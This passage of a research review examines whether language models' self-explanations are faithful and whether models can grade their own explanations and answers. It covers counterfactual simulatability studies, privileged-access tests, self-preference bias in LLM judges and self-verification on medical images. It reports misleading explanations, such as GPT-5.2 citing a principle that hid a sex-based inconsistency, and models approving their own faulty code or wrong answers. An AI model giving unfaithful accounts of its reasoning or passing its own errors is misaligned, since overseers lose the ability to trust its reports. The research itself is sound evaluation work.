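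On the three tasks reported in most detail, every model's average was between −0.21 and 0.35. By this measure, models draw on quite different parts of the input when they answer and when they explain. Some of this difference is probably harmless, since writing a grammatical sentence relies on words that aren't needed to choose the answer "positive". Parcalabescu and Frank consider measuring faithfulness an open problem and don't claim to have done it.

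One possible reply is the definition proposed by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. This doesn't refute the objection, because the evidence still consists of outputs. Two different processes can give the same answers on every input that anyone tries, and only one of them can match the explanation. But the definition clarifies how a good score can be used. An explanation that predicts whether a hiring model would treat a similar candidate differently is useful for that purpose whichever weights produced it, but it isn't enough for someone who suspects the model of concealing its reasons.

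### Can someone else use the explanation?

Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers to changed questions. Because researchers choose the changes, the test avoids a weakness of counterfactuals the model writes itself. It also requires the explanation to be useful to someone other than the model.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answer to a similar question. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. They then paired each question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two details, which gave 7,000 pairs. Five other models predicted the answer to the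 second question in each pair, first using only the two questions and the model's first answer, then using the model's explanation of that answer as well.

Suppose a model says that a patient doesn't have heart disease and gives the patient's young age as the reason. The model is then asked about a second patient who is much older but otherwise the same. Someone who has read the explanation should expect the answer to change. If it doesn't, the explanation was misleading.

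Explanations can't add much if the predictor is already nearly always right. The team therefore divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the normalized gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 percent. A negative gain would mean that the explanations lowered accuracy.

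All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11 to 37 percent. In plain accuracy, the improvement was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The smallest models did worst, but the commercial models showed no clear link between gain and size. The gain also varied by subject, averaging 43 percent on diabetes and 6 percent on moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit.

Even perfect explanations wouldn't produce a gain of 100 percent, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The team asked Qwen3-32B each question repeatedly and estimated that its gain could reach at most 78 percent. Its actual gain was 36 percent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall from 100 percent.

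For the models reported individually, 6 to 15 percent of explanations were what the team calls highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the second answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A self-consistency check with another dilemma of the same kind might well have missed this inconsistency, because the stated principle fits the first answer.

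The models didn't generally hide their biases, although that example suggests they did. When they predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two questions differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the main problem is that complicated judgments are hard to put into words. Their tests gave the models no clear incentive to mislead anyone, though, so the results may not apply to a model that has one.

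Some kinds of explanation are also more useful than others for predicting a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested three small open models on questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Explanations that the models wrote after answering improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved it by 18 to 24 points.

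But the reasoning may help predict answers without revealing much about the particular model. When Hong and Roth gave the predictor Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama's own answers. So about three-quarters of the benefit came from information useful for predicting any of the models, such as whether the passage contains an answer.

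Both studies used a language model as the predictor, but people might use the explanations differently. Hong and Roth's earlier *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human users as well as model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive.

Results are less encouraging for behavior that arises in ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches models' responses for unexpected behavior and then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers returned by one function in a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

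Each experiment gives a true or false claim of the form "this edit would change the behavior". Claude Opus 4.8 judged these claims after reading the conversation. Natural language autoencoders and two other tools for reading activations didn't make its judgments more accurate. The autoencoders' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior. But when the edit did change the behavior, the output explicitly stated that one caused the other only 0.6 percent of the time.

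Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their unexpected behavior in prose. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific effects that often didn't occur. A bad explanation can do more harm to a predictor that can already infer much from the conversation. Tests with weak predictors may therefore overstate how much explanations help.

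### Does a model know things about itself that others can't?

The strongest argument for self-explanation is privileged access. If a model has information about itself that nobody can recover from its behavior, an independent explainer would lack that information.

Mayne and colleagues looked for this by replacing each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family:

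| Normalized gain | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The advantage is consistent but small. An outsider's explanation provided between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit of the model's own, even though the outsider knew nothing about the model except one answer. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations contain information that can't be derived from their inputs and outputs. The comparison gives only limited support for this, because an outsider that had seen a thousand of the model's answers might have caught up.

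Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that the advantage might arise because models can observe their own reasoning, or because they learned facts about themselves during training. There may be a simpler reason. A model that gives a lot of weight to cholesterol when it diagnoses heart disease will probably also mention cholesterol when asked to justify a diagnosis. Its explanation would then match its behaviour without any self-observation.

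A fairer test gives the outsider the same evidence. Researchers train a copy of the target model and an unrelated model on identical data to predict the target's behavior. Binder and colleagues introduced this test in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they found a model trained to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations predicted it more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behavior. According to Karvonen and colleagues, however, Binder's team found no such advantage in predicting the effect of hints.

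Li and colleagues did find one for hints, as their earlier result with Qwen showed, and also looked for it inside the network. They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted activations. The scores are correlations multiplied by 100:

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
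| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random adapter | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained adapter | 45.2 | 33.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B described itself better than Qwen did and needed much less training data. With less than 1 percent of the training features, Llama reached 71 percent of its final performance, as rated by a judge model. Qwen reached only 35 percent of its final performance, which was lower than Llama's.

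*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that results of this kind follow from how the networks are built. A model already processes activations in its own format, whereas an outsider must learn to translate them. The table supports this. The large Llama model needs an adapter, a small added layer that converts the other model's activations into a form it can use. When Li and colleagues trained the adapter in advance, the large model caught up on new features, though not on whole activations. Llama-3-8B, a separate but closely related model, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. A model's advantage in explaining itself therefore seems to come from its similarity to the subject, which is greatest when the two are the same model.

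That advantage can still be useful. If the aim is to get good descriptions of features efficiently, it matters little whether they come from introspection or from a convenient format. But an advantage that comes from format weakens the claim that self-explanation provides information no outsider could have.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the effects of changing their activations. They ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and checked whether the answer changed. After training, Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent for Llama's predictions about Qwen. Llama's predictions about itself were exactly right 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 41.7 percent for Qwen's predictions about Llama.

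Most of this advantage didn't depend on seeing the activation. When the researchers withheld it, Qwen's score for itself fell only to 59.9 percent and Llama's to 45.2 percent, both still higher than the score of an outsider that could see the activation. Perhaps each model did well because it would complete such sentences in much the same way as the copy it was predicting.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested more directly whether a model has access to its own internal states. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, he added an activation pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, while a model was processing a simple request. He then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In at least some trials, it named the concept. This is good evidence of some access, because nobody could have known about the added pattern from the request alone. But it doesn't show that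 the model can explain how it reached an ordinary answer.

Later work has tried to close that gap. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple signals in their own processing. The parts of the network that detect anomalies also produced these reports. The results don't settle whether models have privileged access without such training. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model learned from a fixed set of explanations while its behavior gradually changed. Its own explanations came to fit its new behavior better than the behavior described in the training examples. Imitation alone doesn't easily explain this, because the examples contained no information about the change.

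The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from Song and colleagues (2025), who asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was, and another model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately. The first model's report seems to have relied on the style of the sentence, which anyone could see, rather than on introspection.

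Song's team also compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. This negative result is notable because the probabilities certainly exist inside the model and affect every word it writes.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the fairer test on behavior from ordinary use. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge which edits would change their own behavior, and also trained each model on the same data about the other. Each model judged the other's behavior as well as the other judged its own. This suggests that, at least in models of this size, another model could learn most of what a model learns about its own behavior from such training if given the same data.

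A model's advantage over an outsider therefore depends on what the outsider is allowed to know. The model often has an advantage over an outsider that has seen one answer, and sometimes over one trained on the same data, especially when the task involves reading activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

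### Explaining well is different from grading well

Even clear evidence of privileged access wouldn't show that a model can grade its own explanations. A model might explain itself better than an outsider does and still be unable to tell its good explanations from its bad ones.

Suppose 70 percent of a model's explanations of its own answers are good, compared with 60 percent of an outsider's. The model is the better explainer, but if it approves all its explanations, its approval doesn't help distinguish the good ones from the bad. A model might also explain itself badly but recognize its failures, in which case its grades would be useful even though most of its explanations weren't.

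Most of the evidence above concerns the first claim. Mayne and colleagues compared the average value of explanations from different sources, and Li and colleagues compared the accuracy of different explainers. Neither group asked a model to pick out its own misleading explanations.

In an early result that bears on the second claim, Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations tended to help predictors more when the models stated higher confidence. This is encouraging, but the models were stating confidence in their answers, not their explanations. A model may be most confident about cases that depend on one obvious factor, which are also the easiest to explain. GPT-5.2 could have been quite sure that the car should continue but wrong about why.

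The yes-or-no claims that Karvonen and colleagues used come closer to a test of grading. "Renaming the inputs would remove the error" is in effect a short explanation of the error, and a model that answers yes or no is grading it. Even the false claims were plausible, because the system that investigated the behavior had chosen them for testing. Training improved the models' judgments substantially. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every true claim is ranked above every false one, the trained models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation.

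Models can learn to grade explanations of their own behavior, but in this experiment they showed no special ability to do so. The explanations came from an investigator, and a model might be worse at rejecting one it had written itself.

In a direct test, models would grade their own explanations before researchers measured how well those explanations predicted behavior. Researchers could then compare how often the models approved helpful and misleading explanations. Overall accuracy wouldn't be enough. Mayne and colleagues classed about 8 percent of GPT-5.2's explanations as highly misleading. If the model's only task were to catch those, it could approve every explanation and be right about 92 percent of the time without catching any.

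## Do graders favour their own work?

A grader that approves too many bad explanations may be lenient with every author, or especially lenient with itself. Extra leniency toward itself is called self-preference. Measuring it requires comparing the score a model gives its own output with the score that output deserves. Nearly all experiments on self-preference had models grade answers, code or summaries, so their results apply only partly to explanations.

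### Preference and quality

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and compare their answers with a rival's, and an answer key shows which answer is better for each question.

| Grader (all numbers invented) | Own answer is better | Grader picks its own answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 times | 80 times | 0 |
| B | 50 times | 65 times | 15 |
| C | 20 times | 35 times | 15 |

A picks its own answers most often, but no more often than their quality justifies. C usually picks the competing model's answers, yet it shows as much self-preference as B. We therefore can't tell whether a model favours its own answers from how often it picks them unless we also know how good they are.

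Even an excess of zero can hide mistakes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the excess into credit the grader didn't earn and merit it failed to recognize:

excess = (1 − w) × u − w × (1 − m)

Here *w* is the share of comparisons in which the grader's own answer is better, *u* is the rate at which the grader picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and *m* is the rate at which it does so when that answer is better. Suppose A's answer is worse in 20 cases and better in 80, and A picks its own answer in 10 of the 20 and 70 of the 80. Then *u* is 0.5, *m* is 0.875, and the excess is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The totals look fair even though A picks its own answer in half the cases where that answer is worse. For this reason, several studies look only at cases where the grader's own answer is worse.

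### Early findings

According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models agreed well with people when grading but had several biases, including self-enhancement, the tendency to favor their own text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two explanations from 2024. Panickssery and colleagues found that models favored their own text more strongly when they were better at recognizing it. Wataoka and colleagues suggested that graders favor familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can predict a text well, as it usually can with its own writing.

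According to Roytburg and colleagues, early tests didn't check whether the outputs models preferred were actually better. Later studies have tried different ways of separating preference from quality.

### One answer, several graders

One way to hold quality fixed is to have several models grade the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Eight models answered every question, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The measure for each answer was

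rank bias = average rank from the seven other graders − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best. If the other graders place an answer fourth on average and its author places it second, the rank bias is +2.

| Grader | Ranks its own answer above a rival's | Average rank bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 |
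| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer above a rival's, but the other graders also rated its answers best overall, so most of that preference was probably deserved. Qwen3.8 27B wrote the weakest answers and seldom ranked them above a rival's, but still placed them a little higher than the other graders did.

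Raw scores can also mislead. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, but ranked them more than two places higher. It presumably scores all answers strictly.

A gap between a model's grade for its own answer and other graders' grades doesn't show which is right, and the physicians who were to check the answers hadn't finished. A model could also favor its own answer for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. If it wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will approve that advice in any answer, while graders without that error will mark it down.

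### When the grader doesn't know the answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this problem. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and a model has answered C. When it compares its own answer with a correct one, it picks its own. That looks like self-preference, but the model may simply not know the answer. The team therefore replaced the model's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked it to choose again. If it picks the substitute just as often, authorship made no difference:

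excess for own work = chance of picking its own worse answer − chance of picking another model's worse answer

A replication of experiments from four earlier studies covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference disappeared. Only 51 percent of the earlier results remained statistically significant, and in 44 percent of the experiments the model showed no self-preference or favored the substitute.

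The average conceals large differences. It appears to count a preference for the substitute as a reduction of more than 100 percent, which offsets models that kept much of their bias. Some of those models stand out on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (the middle column follows by subtraction):

| Grader | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) |
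|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

In both families, the larger model had the larger excess, though each row is based on only 50 to 145 questions. Asking models to reason step by step before choosing reduced the excess in some cases and raised it in others.

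The result was the opposite on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries about half the time, but it picked other models' inferior summaries even more often, by 18 points on one dataset and 23 on the other. The samples were small, and GPT-5 rather than a person judged which summaries were inferior, but these results don't support the idea that GPT-4 favored its own summaries.

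A substitute could be more obviously wrong than the grader's own answer, which would exaggerate the excess. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by keeping only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the grader. The results were similar, though less precise, which suggests that the remaining excess isn't just the grader agreeing with its own conclusion.

A model that favours its own answers only slightly can still be a poor grader. On questions it got wrong, Llama 3.1 8B preferred a wrong answer to the correct one about 35 percent of the time, whether or not the wrong answer was its own. Someone who relies on its approval is misled just as often as if self-preference had caused the errors.

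### Yes-or-no criteria

Breaking a judgment into smaller questions might reduce bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. When graders compared the answers on one quality at a time instead of overall, self-preference fell by 31.5 percent on average.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, went further and used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a particular test. Twelve models graded one another's outputs and their own. For each grader, the team counted how often it passed a criterion that the output had really failed:

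ratio = false acceptance rate for its own output ÷ average false acceptance rate for unrelated models' output

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions such as "no commas", nearly all the ratios were above 1, but few were clearly above it. On programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly said that its own code passed 38 percent of the tests it had failed. It made the same mistake on 1.9 percent of the tests that unrelated models' code had failed, which gives a ratio of about 20. Most of the other graders had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2. Itemized, objective criteria therefore don't remove the bias.

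GPT-5's ratio partly reflects its skill. It fails fewer tests than the other models, and the errors behind its failures tend to be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared it only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tests that both models' code had failed, the ratio was 5.5. This comparison controls for test difficulty, but GPT-5 may still accept its own faulty code because it misinterprets the problem in the same way when grading as it did when writing the code.

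The bias also isn't universal. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, after allowing for its general leniency. But Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own answers than with unrelated models' answers, with a ratio of 0.71. The benchmark had no answer key, so the team used the majority vote of five models as the reference.

Pombal and colleagues then examined three possible causes:

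- Length. On programming problems, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a model's outputs to 5.32 for the longest. The rise was slight on the medical benchmark, and there was no clear trend for simple instructions. Longer outputs may just be harder to check.
- Familiarity. Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, models still favored their own, with a ratio of 1.48. Familiarity therefore doesn't explain all of the bias there. Models had too few unfamiliar outputs of their own to test the rest of the range.
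- Self-recognition. The team asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for their own outputs that they claimed and 0.72 for those they didn't. For simple instructions, it was 1.16 and 1.09, a difference that could be due to chance.

On programming problems, whether a model recognises its own work looks like the best predictor of whether it favours that work, but the causation could be reversed. A model that thinks some code is correct may be more willing to say it wrote that code.

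### Telling a grader who wrote the work

Labels avoid this difficulty because the researcher decides what the grader believes about authorship. Chae and colleagues also avoided differences in writing style by having ten models choose from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing story elements, such as events and characters. Each model chose 20 sentences for a story and did this 30 times. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7.

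Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. After the team adjusted statistically for the quality of each author's selections and the strictness of each grader, an excess of 0.18 points remained. Leaving out two graders that gave nearly every selection the same few scores reduced the excess to 0.003. Each model had a recognizable taste in story elements, so if familiarity alone caused self-preference, some self-preference should have remained.

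For the labeled test, the team paired one of the grader's own selections with one from another model that the grader had already scored about equally. The grader then scored each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model", so half the labels were false.

| Average score | Labeled as the grader's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
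| Really the grader's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the real author made almost no difference. The team had matched the pairs on the grader's own earlier scores, so the experiment was unlikely to find an effect of the real author. It is much better evidence about the labels, because only the label changed.

All ten models gave work higher scores when it was labeled as their own. Compared with their scores without labels, six raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labeled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the rest. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

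A result from Ansari and colleagues seems to conflict with this. When they showed graders the name of the model behind each medical answer, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. But real names, unlike the anonymous labels, carry reputations. If the other graders ranked Claude Opus 5 higher once they saw its name, the gap between their rankings of Opus and its ranking of itself would shrink. Opus was the only model with a statistically clear reduction of its own, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

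A model that grades an explanation directly after writing it can see from the conversation that the explanation is its own, even without an authorship label.

### Hiding the author

A new conversation removes that information, but a model might still recognize its own style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to prevent this. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each choice. The same models then compared pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. When the wrong answer was the grader's own, the grader was more likely to pick it if it also identified that answer as its own (correlation 0.63).

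In one experiment, another model replaced two words in the grader's answer with synonyms. This made graders less likely to recognize their own answers and more likely to reject them when they were wrong. Mistral Small, for example, picked the correct answer over its own wrong one 33.5 percent of the time, up from 26.8 percent. Kimi K2's rate rose from 28.8 to 32.2 percent.

The same edits had much less effect on graders that hadn't written either answer, and human raters found the edited versions as good as the originals, so worse writing doesn't explain the change. But the benefit was modest, since both models still picked their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

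Mahbub and Feng then had the grader paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's style. They expected this to remove the remaining clues, but graders became more likely to identify their own answers and to pick their own wrong answers. When the styles match, a grader can still choose the answer it agrees with, and it apparently also identifies that answer as its own.

A grader can favor its own work because it recognizes it or because it still holds the belief behind the mistake. Removing labels, starting a new conversation and changing the wording make recognition harder, but they don't correct a mistaken belief. GPT-3.5-turbo would probably approve the label "legal language" for feature 476 whoever worded it. Correcting the mistake takes a grader that doesn't share the belief, or a measurement of the subject. Mahbub and Feng conclude that no one can eliminate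 self-preference completely, because a grader would have to ignore its own beliefs about what is correct.

Some of the bias they measured may also reflect a lack of knowledge rather than favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same set of questions and reported results for three graders. Llama 4 Scout still had an excess of 6.5 points, while the two smaller models had none.

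### Do these results apply to explanations?

Mahbub and Feng came closest to testing explanations when they swapped the reasons in each pair of answers, so that the grader's own reason accompanied its rival's choice and vice versa. The three larger models became more likely to pick the rival's correct choice when it came with their own reason. A model's preference for its own explanation can apparently outweigh its preference for its earlier answer. However, the larger models may have written more persuasive reasons, which the experiment didn't control for. The graders were also choosing the correct answer, not judging whether a reason was faithful.

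*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) compared how models ranked explanations written by several models. Each model ranked its own explanations higher than the other models ranked them, most noticeably DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. As in the medical study, the models ranked the same explanations, so differences in quality can't account for the gap, but differences in belief could. A model's explanation sets out that model's view, so the model can be expected to agree with it even without recognizing it as its own.

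Models can also favor accounts they didn't write. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had models and people rate samples of a model's behavior. The models' ratings tended to agree with the rated model's description of itself, but the human ratings of the same samples did not. If graders share a bias like this, neither hiding the author nor using a different model as the grader will remove it.

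None of these experiments measured how often a model approves its own unfaithful explanations compared with equally unfaithful ones by other models. Roytburg and colleagues' control would work well here. Researchers could use recorded activations to find overly broad feature labels written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other models, then ask GPT-3.5-turbo whether each label is right. If it approved 80 percent of its own bad labels and 70 percent of the others, self-preference would account for ten percentage points. Even if hiding the author removed all ten, the model would still approve 70 percent of bad labels, so its approval would remain weak evidence that a label is right.

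## Can a model catch the errors in its own answers?

In self-verification experiments, a model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is right. The experiments measure how often the model approves its own mistakes, whether or not it favors its own work. Most use questions with an answer key, so researchers can count the wrong answers it accepts.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

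Suppose a model has to solve 2x² − 7x + 3 = 0. Finding a solution takes several steps, and the model can make a mistake in any of them. Checking an answer takes a single substitution. For x = 3, the left side is 18 − 21 + 3 = 0, so 3 is a solution. If the model had answered x = 2, the check would contradict it, because the left side is 8 − 14 + 3 = −3. A model that made a mistake in solving the equation will probably not repeat it in the check, because substitution is a different calculation.

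A model has a gap between generating and verifying if it judges answers better than it produces them. One way to look for this gap is to compare how often the model answers correctly with how often it judges its own answers correctly. But a model that approves everything it writes gets the same score on both. If six of its ten answers are right, it has also judged six correctly. Rejecting only a few of its wrong answers would then be enough to show a gap, even if it still approved all the others. The likelihood ratio is a stricter measure, because it is 1 for a model that approves everything.

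In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that checking an answer to a question about an image is often no easier than answering the question. If a model has answered that a scan shows two nodules, for example, it has to count the nodules again to check that answer. Jin and colleagues also cite *Mind the Gap* (2025), by Yuda Song and colleagues, as evidence of limits to how much a model can improve by checking itself.

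### Wrong answers about medical images

Jin and colleagues tested six small open models that take images and text on five sets of medical questions. Each model answered the questions. Then, in a new conversation, it received the image, the question and its answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models judged 71.0 percent of their wrong answers to be correct.

The value of a pass also depends on how often the models accept right answers. On PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, they accepted 85.2 percent of right answers and 72.5 percent of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 85.2 ÷ 72.5, or 1.18. If an answer had a 60 percent chance of being right beforehand, a pass would raise that to only 64 percent, and a fail would lower it to 45 percent.

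One of the models, Phi-4, often approved both an answer and its opposite. The team proposed the opposite answer in 68 cases where Phi-4 had accepted a yes or a no, and Phi-4 accepted the opposite too in 63 of them.

Medical images are a hard case. Five models had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on samples of everyday images than on medical ones.

The models were also more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six without telling it which model had written each one. They adjusted the results for how lenient each grader was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the grader had written it. A grader that accepts 60 percent of other models' errors would accept 78 to 93 percent of its own.

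This own-error effect can arise without self-preference, because whatever misled a model when it answered can mislead it again when it checks. Self-preference may still contribute, since the models also favored their own correct answers. On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, but most of that difference came from Gemma 4. Two of the six models showed a weaker preference for their wrong answers.

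Hiding the first answer doesn't help much either. When the models attempted questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0 percent of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Under a stricter analysis, only about 8 percent of the new answers were correct. Checking an answer only by answering again and comparing will therefore usually confirm an error. This method accepted 83 to 95 percent of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, which is even more than simply asking the model accepted.

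Having the original image also did little to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. When the team replaced each image with the most similar one available, the models still accepted 66 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70 percent of the right ones. The new image may often have shown the same condition, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the images.

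False acceptances do more damage when a model uses them to revise its answer. In another experiment, the models answered, checked themselves and revised over five rounds, and their average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the models had accepted them.

### A test that the answer could fail

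To remedy this, Jin and colleagues developed MirageCheck, which tries to give image questions something like substitution. It rechecks only the answers that the model has already accepted. Suppose the model has answered "two nodules":

1. In a new conversation, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. This time it says "three".
2. The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as "Where in the scan is each nodule?"
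3. In another new conversation, the model sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It records what it observes.
4. The model reads this observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports, and the approval stands only if it picks "two".

The answer "three" doesn't count as a vote against "two". It only helps the model work out what to look for.

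On PMC-VQA, Jin and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of rechecking accepted answers. The likelihood ratios follow from their acceptance rates:

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 85.2% | 72.5% | 1.18 |
| Asking, then rejecting some at random | 76.9% | 66.3% | 1.16 |
| Asking, then comparing with a new answer | 81.3% | 64.9% | 1.25 |
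| MirageCheck | 68.6% | 40.3% | 1.70 |

Random rejection lowers both acceptance rates by about the same proportion, so a pass is no more informative than before. With MirageCheck, a pass would raise the chance that an answer is right from 60 to 72 percent, but the method rejects about twice as many right answers as asking once does. Its rejections are also hardly more informative, since a fail would lower the chance to 44 percent, compared with 45 percent for asking once.

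Across all five datasets, the strongest alternative to MirageCheck was to have the model describe the image before seeing the proposed answer. MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was lower by 14.6 points in the paper's averages by model, but by 19.4 points in its averages by dataset. These figures should match because both cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset, so although the improvement looks real, its size is uncertain.

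Writing a good test question seems to matter more than hiding the answers. On part of one dataset, skipping the step that writes the question raised the false acceptance rate from 53 to 72 percent. Letting the model see both answers while it examined the image raised the rate by only 3 points.

The models also often failed to use evidence that settled the question. In a smaller experiment, five models judged claims about where a region lay in a scan, such as whether its center was left or right of the middle. They were correct in 48 percent of attempts. When Jin and colleagues gave them the exact coordinate they needed, this rose to only 57 percent. A true but irrelevant coordinate didn't improve accuracy.

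MirageCheck prevented the decline in the five-round experiment but didn't improve the answers. The models' average accuracy stayed at about 41 percent, and each answer took about nine calls to the model.

### Asking for a probability

Instead of a verdict, a model can give the probability that its answer is true. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, traces this approach to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, who found that such self-evaluations are sometimes useful. Phalod, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, asks a model whether its answer is correct and calculates

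confidence = P("True") ÷ (P("True") + P("False"))

from the probabilities the model gives to each word as its next token.

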